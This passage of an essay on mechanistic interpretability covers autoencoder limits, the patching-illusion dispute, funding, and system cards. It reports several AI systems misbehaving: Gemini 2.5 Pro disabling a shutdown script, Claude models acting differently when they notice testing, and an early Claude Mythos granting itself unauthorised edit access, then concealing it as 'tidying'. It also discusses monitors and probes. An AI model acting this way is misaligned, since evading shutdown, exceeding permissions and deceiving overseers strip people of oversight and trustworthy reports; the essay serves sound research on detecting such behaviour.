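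This is a problem for enumerative safety, the idea in Nanda's guide of searching all of a model's features for signs of deception. A developer who searched a small autoencoder and found nothing suspicious wouldn't know whether the model lacked such a feature or the autoencoder was too small to include it. A larger autoencoder might contain the feature only as part of a combination that she didn't recognise. Leask and colleagues, who include Nanda, are unsure whether a true set of basic units exists, and they recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders.

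### High scores for networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe, so researchers often have a language model read passages that activate a feature and write a description, such as "dates". The researchers then highlight words in a set of passages and ask a language model to judge, from the description alone, which of the highlighted words activated the feature. The better it does, the higher the feature's interpretability score.

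Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high automated interpretability score means that the network has learned something. They made copies of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and gave the copies random weights. They trained autoencoders on the originals and the copies and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

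In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. The scores overlapped for the largest model, but the trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so the numbers no longer identified the word. The scores then fell almost to chance. The scoring therefore detects some structure in the activations, but a network can have that structure without training.

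Part of the explanation may be that simple features are easy to describe. A feature that responds to one word will score well, and features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. The usual score does not reflect this difference, but Heap and colleagues found it by measuring how a feature's activity was spread over different words.

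Their result therefore counts against using the score alone, but it doesn't show that autoencoder features from trained models are meaningless. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the paper under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which readers could easily mistake for a judgment of autoencoders in general. The current title refers only to the metrics, so someone who reads only the title is less likely to make that mistake.

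If a company cited high interpretability scores as evidence that it understood a model, an outsider would have to ask how a copy of the model with random weights scored. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of control.

### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

In late 2023 and early 2024, two groups of specialists disagreed about whether a form of activation patching produces false explanations. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied patching activations along a single direction while leaving the rest unchanged. If the model's answer changes as expected, a researcher may conclude that the model uses this direction to carry the information being studied. Makelov and colleagues argued that patching can produce the expected change by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

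Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output through three hidden units:

- The first unit equals *x*, but the output ignores it.
- The second unit is always 0, but if it were anything else, the output would count it double.
- The third unit equals *x*, and the output counts it once.

The output is therefore 0 × *x* + 2 × 0 + 1 × *x* = *x*, and only the third unit contributes to it.

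Now suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run in which it was 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Between the runs, the first unit differs by 4 and the second by 0, so patching along this direction adds 2 to each. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though neither of the patched units normally affects the output.

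Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and also reported it in GPT-2. When an unfinished sentence has Mary and John visit a shop and John hand some milk to somebody, the model can correctly predict "Mary" as the next word. They found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, even though earlier research suggested that this layer contributed very little to the task. The same effect might also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a part of the model that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues did not reject patching along directions altogether. In another part of GPT-2, they found a direction that appeared to carry the name order and confirmed its role with further experiments.

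Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find these directions, so they had a stake in the answer. They first showed that the test for an illusion could reject a correct explanation. The test removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output, then repeats the patch with what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. The third unit in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues had accepted as the right answer, failed this test when Wu and colleagues applied it. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8, while the full patch would have raised it to 5.

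Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patching the suspect layers produced the expected change of name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had relied instead on how far patching shifted the relative probabilities of the two names. Wu and colleagues pointed out that this measure can reach about 50% without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. They also said that the directions found in the factual recall experiments would probably not work for other facts, because Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts.

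The two groups still agreed on a good deal. Wu and colleagues accepted that the effect would be common, reproduced some of the GPT-2 results, and called the work extremely valuable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had given them feedback on a draft of the reply.

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation should do. Makelov and colleagues wanted to identify what the model uses when nobody is interfering with it. For that purpose, a pathway that becomes active only because of the patch is misleading. Wu and colleagues considered such pathways facts about how networks work, and said a well-supported example would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

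In 2025, Méloux and colleagues cited the exchange as a dispute that people could resolve by stating the purpose of an explanation. They read Wu and colleagues as arguing, in part, that explanations found by their method still help people predict and control a model. That account leaves out much of the reply, which also criticises the definition of an illusion, the choice of measure and the design of the experiments. People who agree on the purpose of an explanation could still disagree about whether a 4.2% success rate is meaningful.

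Makelov and colleagues used a loaded word, "illusion", but defined it precisely enough for Wu and colleagues to calculate where the definition was wrong. A vague accusation that the method was "not really mechanistic" would have been much harder to answer.

### What irrelevant neuroscience does to readers

Experiments on neural networks show how a claim about mechanisms can be wrong, but they don't test whether mechanistic language makes people more likely to believe it. The closest evidence of that comes from studies of explanations that mention the brain.

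In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble seeing things from another person's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some versions of each explanation also included a claim that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

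The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, and it lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

In 2014, Scurich and Shniderman wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that most attempts to replicate this result, and a similar finding about brain images, had failed. In their own two experiments, participants read a newspaper article about a made-up neuroscience study. They tended to find the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive if the result agreed with what they already believed, and to criticise the same study if it didn't.

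*Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) combined 60 experiments, with 13,088 participants in total. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who sees the neuroscience gives a higher rating than about 60% of those who don't. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.22) to a fairly large positive one (0.72). Bennett and McLaughlin also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

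The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfied they were, or how well they thought they understood, than when they gave mock jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was. So a person can find an explanation more satisfying without deciding differently. In a short post about their work, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (2023), Bennett and McLaughlin add that the neuroscience doesn't change how much people actually understand.

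In an online study reported in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors, to rate explanations from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. Some experts still gave a 2 or a 3 to explanations that only restated the finding.

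Their classroom experiment, which used only the item about overestimating other people's knowledge, had a different result. The 887 biology and biochemistry students who took part between 2008 and 2022 rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience barely changed their low ratings of the bad explanation. In the online study, ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as between good and bad explanations, so a single example is weak evidence of the general effect.

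### Whether the word "mechanistic" would have the same effect

Language about a network's mechanisms would probably also impress people. Väth and colleagues cite research from 2016 in which people preferred explanations that referred to smaller parts or more basic processes, in several sciences besides psychology. Explaining a chatbot's behaviour in terms of attention heads refers to smaller parts in this way.

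In nine experiments with 6,698 participants, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) found that jargon sometimes made explanations more satisfying to laypeople even though it made them harder to understand. The participants assumed that the jargon filled gaps in the explanation. A minister who reads that a company used "mechanistic interpretability" might make the same assumption about gaps in a safety case. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports a finding by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo that people prefer an explanation if it also names the phenomenon, even when the name explains nothing.

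But a different name for the field might not help. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, a 2015 follow-up to the original study, compared neuroscience jargon with plain references to the brain in an experiment with 159 people, who responded no differently to the two. If the same is true of descriptions of neural networks, "research on model internals" would reassure a lay reader just as much as "mechanistic interpretability", and loose use of the latter term would not be the cause of the reassurance.

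The comparison with neuroscience has limits. Neuroscience has a prestige that the study of artificial networks may lack, and people who worry about AI might find talk of "circuits" inside a chatbot unsettling. Specialists who use interpretability methods probably resemble the neuroscience experts, who were not impressed by irrelevant details. Officials and executives may respond more like the novices, but they usually have advisers and more time than people taking an online survey.

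None of these experiments varied only the word "mechanistic" and then asked people to judge whether an AI system was safe. Researchers could test this with three versions of a summary of the same probe result, calling the work "mechanistic interpretability", "research on model internals" or "a statistical analysis of the model". Comparing responses to the first two would show the effect of the label, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of mentioning the model's internals. Half the copies of each version could also state that the researchers had not changed any activations, to test whether this caveat corrects a mistaken impression.

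Participants should have to decide something, such as whether to approve the model's release or ask for more tests, because satisfaction ratings may exaggerate the effect on decisions. If the label's effect on a rating were as large as the average effect of irrelevant neuroscience, the researchers would need about 250 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Recruiting that many members of the public would be easy, but finding 750 people who approve AI systems for a living, whose answers would matter most, would be much harder.

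## Decisions about funding, hiring and research agendas

Google DeepMind has published the fullest record of a decision about people and research priorities in this field. Its mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks.

### What Google DeepMind's team changed

The change began with sparse autoencoders. Nanda (2025) says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team he leads spent most of 2024 on them. The team judged an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations while using only a few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a better score mattered, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

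The team then tried autoencoders on a practical task. In an early 2025 update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes to detect harmful requests, even when the user had added a jailbreak. They tested the probes on prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to do well on these, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

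An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

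The autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data, such as harmful and harmless prompts that differed in whether they ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do similar work.

Smith and colleagues said their own results alone would not have changed the team's direction. They were also influenced by parallel studies, including one by Kantamneni and colleagues, that reported poor results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. These studies were not all independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote the Kantamneni paper too. The team made autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. It planned to study differences between versions of a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering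 instead.

In December the team went further and changed its overall goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that progress towards complete reverse engineering had been disappointing, both in the team's own work and elsewhere. Autoencoders still left part of the activations unexplained. Models often compensated when researchers disabled a component, which made causal experiments hard to interpret. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only speculate about.

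The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that behaved differently when it noticed a test. Its measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested. They had found the direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might have contained something related to misalignment, but doubts it.

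The team now begins most projects with a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on current models that stands in for a goal for future models. They try the simplest methods first, even if these don't use the model's internals. They can still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

This can take the team far from its old work. In one investigation, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They never needed to examine its activations, so this investigation was not mechanistic interpretability even in the broad sense.

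The team still called itself the mechanistic interpretability team when it announced the change, and said it didn't particularly care about the name. Its series of posts on the forum LessWrong was called *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* around that time, but had become *GDM Interp Progress Updates* by mid-2026. Google DeepMind's safety group had already dropped the word "mechanistic" from at least one job advertisement, which invited applications in early 2025 for "Applied Interpretability Research".

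### Results explain the change better than wording

Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on autoencoders months before it announced its new goal and the broad definition that went with it, which suggests that the results prompted the change. Its reasons would be just as strong if it had called its field "research on model internals", because the ordinary probe would still have beaten the autoencoder. The team also asks whether the new approach is "really mech interp" and answers that it is not, adding that "Semantics are unimportant here."

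The name may have influenced the team's earlier choices. In the announcement, the team urges researchers not to limit themselves to work that "looks like" classic mechanistic interpretability, and admits to a bias towards fancy techniques. Nanda's 2022 guide listed probing under "Non-MI Techniques", and in 2025 a probe outperformed the autoencoders. A researcher who saw probes as outside the field could easily have put off trying them.

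If that happened, the harm came from using the term too strictly, since a looser definition would have made probes an obvious thing to try. But there is no evidence that the 2022 list delayed anyone, and the metrics the team chose in 2024 are a simpler explanation for the slow progress. The researchers couldn't tell from a better score for reconstructing activations whether an autoencoder would help them do anything.

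All of this relies on the team's own account. The team denies that it changed direction to prove itself useful to Google, and outsiders can't check what managers said in private. But Smith and colleagues published enough detail about their experiment for others to judge whether its results justified the decision about autoencoders. The case for abandoning complete reverse engineering depends on a broader judgment about the field that other specialists dispute.

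### The defence of ambitious work

In *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares behavioural experiments to looking for a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's state directly, may discover that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks understanding mechanisms could similarly help tell apart two explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming.

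His other main argument is that understanding why a fix works helps with future models. A developer who changes a model until it behaves well, without knowing why the change worked, won't know when it might stop working. If she understands the mechanism, she has a better chance of predicting which later changes to the model would stop the fix from working.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work has stalled. The 2022 account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, and he can only guess that the method will extend to existing ones. He also says every current method scores zero on the strongest available tests. Gao takes this to mean researchers have a clear measure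 to improve on, though a sceptical funder could reasonably see it as a reason to fund other work.

One writer, replying to Gao, asks what he means by "ambitious mech interp". If the goal is for a person to be able to answer any question about a model, the writer considers it unattainable, because even a single answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. If Gao only wants explanations that are more robust than those of the pragmatic approach, the writer doesn't see why he should call the work ambitious. Yet the writer likes most of the projects Gao describes and thinks they may not disagree much about what to do. So some of this dispute comes from vague wording, although the unclear word is "ambitious", not "mechanistic".

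David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, objected to the emphasis on practical tasks. At a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, he answered Nanda's post with a story about Venetian glassmaking, which he retells in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) summarises him as arguing that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

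The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should work this way, but thinks curiosity-driven research already gets more than its share of effort because many researchers find it appealing. It recommends that the next researcher to choose a project take a more practical approach, but doesn't ask others to stop reverse engineering. It concedes that it can't easily tell whether reverse engineering is overcrowded. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, takes a position between them, arguing that each is right about something important but misses something else.

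These disagreements are mainly about how research makes progress. Even if researchers agreed on a definition of mechanistic interpretability, a laboratory would still have to decide how many people should work without a practical goal, and for how long.

### Which kind of interpretability is worth the money?

The two senses of mechanistic interpretability can make compatible claims about its value look contradictory. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a sceptic, who specifies that he means reverse engineering, says that current work is not yet useful and explains little of what models do. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability has already improved AI systems. One of his examples is a 2013 method that finds which parts of an image affect a network and that helped researchers build a leading image classifier.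 That method is close to the saliency maps that Olah wanted to distinguish his work from when he coined "mechanistic interpretability".

The sceptic and Potts could both be right, but someone who read only their conclusions and assumed both were about the same research would think one of them must be wrong.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that many of the risks of AI come from people's inability to see how models work. Developers can't reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, and they struggle to find firm evidence that the risks are real.

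Interpretability in the broad sense could serve some of these aims. A probe that reacts when a model conceals something could help researchers find evidence of a risk without explaining how the model conceals it. Ruling out harmful behaviour is much harder, because the behaviour could arise in a part of the model that nobody has explained. Doing so would probably require interpretability in the narrow sense and a nearly complete account of the model.

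Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against the field in the same year, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They criticize mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, in which researchers try to explain a model by working up from its neurons and circuits. They think AI models are too complex for this to succeed. They recommend representation engineering, which starts from patterns spread across many neurons and which Hendrycks developed with Andy Zou and others in 2023.

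Representation engineering uses a model's activations, partly to understand what the model is doing. That part is mechanistic interpretability under the broad definition that Google DeepMind published. A funder who knew only this definition and read only the essay's title might conclude that Hendrycks and Hiscott opposed the research they recommend. She would learn otherwise by reading the essay, where they explain which approach they reject.

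Once the two senses are separated, Amodei and his critics agree that researchers should study the inside of models, but they still disagree about whether research that starts from small components can ever explain a large model. This disagreement matters more because it affects which projects a funder should choose.

Before the announcement, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive, though he didn't expect anything else to do so either. In the same interview he defined the field broadly, as using a model's internals to understand it, so his doubts about Amodei's most demanding aim don't come from a narrow definition.

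He also did not want funders to conclude that they should cut funding for the whole field. He had gone from seeing a small chance of an enormous benefit to seeing a large chance of a moderate one. A funder who accepts this could reasonably spend the same amount, but on different projects.

### How funders describe what they pay for

If a call for proposals relied on the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", applicants and grant officers could easily understand it differently. Some of the largest recent calls describe the work in other terms. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to award about $40 million over five months. The call listed 21 research areas, including activation monitoring, ways of finding features and benchmarks for interpretability. A researcher who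 wanted to use probes to monitor a model could find the right area without deciding whether her work was mechanistic.

Governments have used broader terms than "mechanistic interpretability". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, but does not set a budget for it. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute announced its Alignment Project, with £15 million for research in many areas, including interpretability. Neither description limits funding to work on mechanisms.

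Individual grants can have even broader names. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge a "Technical AI Safety Research Grant" from Coefficient Giving and money from a US health research agency's programme on "Safe and Explainable AI". A reader can't tell from either name whether the money paid for work on circuits, probes or something else.

A broad term like "interpretability" can also mislead, because it covers more types of research than "mechanistic interpretability" does. But applicants still have to describe their projects, and none of these calls gives an example of a grant officer who misunderstood a project.

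The lack of a common definition has a clearer effect on statistics. The host of 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had grown from perhaps a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years. He described the field as using models' internals to study how and why they behave as they do. He would presumably have found fewer people if he had counted only those trying to reverse engineer networks. A foundation can't use his estimate to judge whether ambitious interpretability is short of researchers, and it can't use the sums above either, because they cover much more than interpretability.

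Even an accurate headcount would be a poor guide to what a team achieves. The Anthropic team that worked on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested had only five people, according to the DeepMind announcement.

The term probably influences people entering research, who have asked for "mechanistic interpretability" by name, more than it influences large funders. A student who expected to reverse engineer networks might spend her first year training probes instead, though she might find that probes suit her better.

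### Judging research by its cost and its uses

Barez and colleagues warn that spending too much on mechanistic interpretability could leave AI systems less safe if the same money would have reduced risk sooner through behavioural safeguards or safety training. They advise investors to estimate how much more safety a large investment in interpretability would bring than other uses of the money.

Their main concern is the cost of studying large models. Their example is cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but follow a model's computation across several layers. Training them for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the most capable models are far larger.

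This argument applies much less to some of the work included in the broad sense of the term. Barez and colleagues themselves describe probes as efficient, though often providing only a coarse understanding, and Smith and colleagues found them cheap and very accurate at detecting harmful requests. If a foundation used the cost of transcoders to set its budget for all work on model internals, it could end up cutting the cheapest part. It would need separate cost estimates for each method to avoid this. A single definition of mechanistic interpretability would not remove that need, because even a narrow one would include both cheap and expensive projects.

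Barez and colleagues also warn against waiting for complete understanding before releasing a model, because people would miss out on its benefits in the meantime. They attribute this aim to ambitious interpretability. Gao's essay calls for more research and doesn't ask companies to delay releases, so this warning is no reason to reject his proposal.

Orgad and colleagues suggest judging interpretability research by whether it is "actionable", meaning that it produces insights that help people make decisions about something other than interpretability, such as how to train a model or when to trust its answers. They count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They then ask how precisely the researchers describe the proposed action and how well the researchers have tested whether it works.

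The probe for harmful requests would do well by this standard. An engineer could run it on every prompt and send suspicious ones for further checks, and the team has tested it on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The engineer would still need to compare it with other safeguards, because Orgad and colleagues want comparisons to include ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training. In one benchmark they cite, those alternatives often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

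By contrast, Orgad and colleagues class GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name as work that proposes no specific action and so has none to test. The circuit is closer to the narrow sense of mechanistic interpretability because it comes from causal experiments, whereas the probe shows only a correlation. A funder who used actionability as her only standard would still rank the probe above the circuit, and she could do so without using the word "mechanistic".

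She might also miss an important weakness in the probe. Gao objects to methods that work for unknown reasons, and that objection applies here even if the probe does well on known jailbreaks. Orgad and colleagues partly address it by asking whether results hold for different models and inputs.

Many researchers have not yet met the proposed standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues blame this partly on academic publishing, which rewards new methods more than evidence that anyone can use them.

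A strict version of the standard could also exclude discoveries whose uses only become clear later. Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a type of language model that isn't a transformer. In 2021, a funder who required a specific use could not have known this and might have rejected research on induction heads. Orgad and colleagues agree that funders and reviewers should leave room for exploratory work, but don't say how much of a budget it should receive.

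## Safety claims in model releases and public policy

When a developer releases an AI model, it often publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Customers, journalists and officials may rely on the card without reading the research behind it. If loose use of "mechanistic interpretability" causes false assurance, meaning more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supports, these readers are the most likely to be misled. Irrelevant neuroscience impressed novices more than experts, and few officials are experts on neural networks. Anthropic has described its models' internals in a long series of cards, so what it wrote can be compared with what such a reader might conclude.

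### Why finding nothing proves little

Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a team reports finding no deception circuit, but it examined only 30% of the model's computations (assuming anyone could measure that share). Such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

Finding nothing in this search would be only weak evidence that the model has no harmful mechanism. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model contained one, that the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that the team would certainly recognise it in the 30% it examined. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would contain the mechanism, and the team would find it in 30 of them and miss it in 70. The team would also find nothing in the 900 harmless models. So 70 of the 970 models in which it found nothing would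 be harmful, or about 7.2%, compared with 10% before the search.

More generally, let *p* be the chance beforehand, *c* the share of the model that the team examines, and *d* the chance that it recognises a mechanism in that share. The chance that remains after it finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*)

Starting from 10%, this gives:

| Share examined | Remaining chance if the team recognises every mechanism it examines | Remaining chance if it recognises half of them |
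|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.3% |

A reader who took "mechanistic" to mean that the team had a complete account of the model would put the chance of a harmful mechanism at zero. If she were an official willing to accept a 5% chance, this mistake would lead her to wrongly approve the model after the 30% search. If she were willing to accept 8%, she would approve it even if she understood the search perfectly, so the mistake would not change her decision.

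The assumption that the mechanism could be anywhere is crude, because researchers look first where they expect trouble. If the 30% they examined had an 80% chance of including any harmful mechanism, finding nothing would lower the chance that one exists to about 2.2%. But researchers may choose the wrong parts to examine. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 autoencoder features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. A feature with a harmless-sounding description could still contribute to deception. Barez and colleagues also warn that a capable model might learn to compute things in ways that resist analysis, in which case the examined part would be the least likely place to find those computations.

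Some mistakes would remain even if a team examined everything. A feature can have a plausible description, such as "honesty", even if the model doesn't use it in any later computation. A circuit can be sufficient to produce a behaviour on the test examples but leave out unusual cases or backup pathways. A team might then report that it had removed the whole circuit for deception when a backup had taken over. An autoencoder is a substitute for the model and may reproduce its activations by a different computation, so finding no deception mechanism in the autoencoder doesn't show that the model has none.

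Careful reverse engineering doesn't remove the problem either. Barez and colleagues recount that Chughtai and others explained in 2023 how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things. In 2024 Stander and others argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 Wu and others showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader account that included them. These networks were tiny and specialists had studied them closely for years, which is reason to be cautious about any claim to have fully explained a commercial model.

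Barez and colleagues want researchers to state what share of the behaviours, features or computations they examined, which tools they used, and what those tools can miss. For example, a team that searched only the components and connections whose attribution scores were in the top 10% should say so when it reports finding no deception circuit, and should not claim that the model has none. They also want researchers to combine analysis of a model's internals with behavioural tests, attempts to make the model fail and, where possible, formal proofs.

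Their wording is a clear improvement for specialists. But an official may not know that an attribution score is an estimate of how much a component affects the output, and she could easily read "top 10%" as the 10% that matters. Renaming the field would not help her. A plain statement that the team looked at part of the model and could have missed something elsewhere would probably serve her better.

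### What Anthropic reported about its models' internals

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section called "White-box interpretability investigations", where "white-box" means only that the researchers could see inside the model. They compared its internal representations at different stages of training, probed for signs that it recognised tests, and suppressed those representations to see how its behaviour changed. Suppressing them raised measured misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%, the result that Google DeepMind's team took as its main example. A customer who had seen only the 0% figure would have been too confident in the model's safety, and the work on internals gave a reason for less confidence.

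Nanda admires this result but calls the method "incredibly stupid". He contrasts it with an older hope that researchers could fully reverse engineer a model and then say for sure that it contained no deception. Anthropic doesn't promise anything like this in its heading, although a reader who already held the older hope might read it that way.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This modest wording is appropriate. One of the tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and Barez and colleagues cite research in which activation oracles gave automated investigators no clear advantage.

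Anthropic again suppressed the model's representations of being tested. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this made the model modestly more likely to go along with misuse and with harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions), and had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model might help with misuse more often in ordinary use than the tests suggested. Or suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same outside a test. The blogger thought Anthropic could have checked which was right without much difficulty. Until somebody does, neither Anthropic nor its readers can tell from the experiment how worried to be.

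Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, attracted much more attention. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes an incident from internal testing. An early version of the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something it shouldn't have had access to. It then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Autoencoder features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. An "activation verbalizer", which Anthropic used to turn activations into ordinary sentences, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

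Transformer reported Anthropic's caveats that such cover-ups were extremely rare and seemed to have occurred only in earlier versions. Anthropic was also "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

The headline says that the model "knows" it is breaking the rules, which is a stronger claim than the evidence from its internals supports. A feature plausibly labelled "concealment" may play no part in what the model does next, and a verbalizer can produce a fluent sentence that is wrong. The interpretation is more believable because the model did remove the traces. If the headline overclaims, it does so through the everyday word "knows", and it makes the model look more dangerous than the evidence warrants, not safer.

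Readers could more easily overestimate how much of Mythos Preview Anthropic had inspected. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on the card, the autoencoder covered one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, in one snapshot from late in training. The researchers used gradients (estimates of how small changes would affect the output) to pick out the important features. *Section 4b*, another page of the notes, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from training and used features for concepts such as deception, distress and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring.

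Monitoring one layer on a sample of transcripts is a sensible way to look for problems. One layer can carry information from all the layers before it, so this covers more of the model than the number of layers suggests. But it would not support a claim that the rest of the model was free of problems, and someone told only that Anthropic monitors its models' internal states would have no reason to guess how limited the monitoring is.

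The result that should have worried readers most is in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, released later that month. According to AllThings.How, a technology site, suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said that the finding needed further work and had not been fully resolved before release. It had also asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the assessment, and the resulting comments mentioned time pressure and open questions about these results. Readers might think Anthropic should have delayed the release, but they could hardly accuse it of using interpretability to make the model look safer.

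When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it was already turning such evidence into scores. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for various internal states. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the state to "a concrete choice or action the model takes". For awareness of being tested, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

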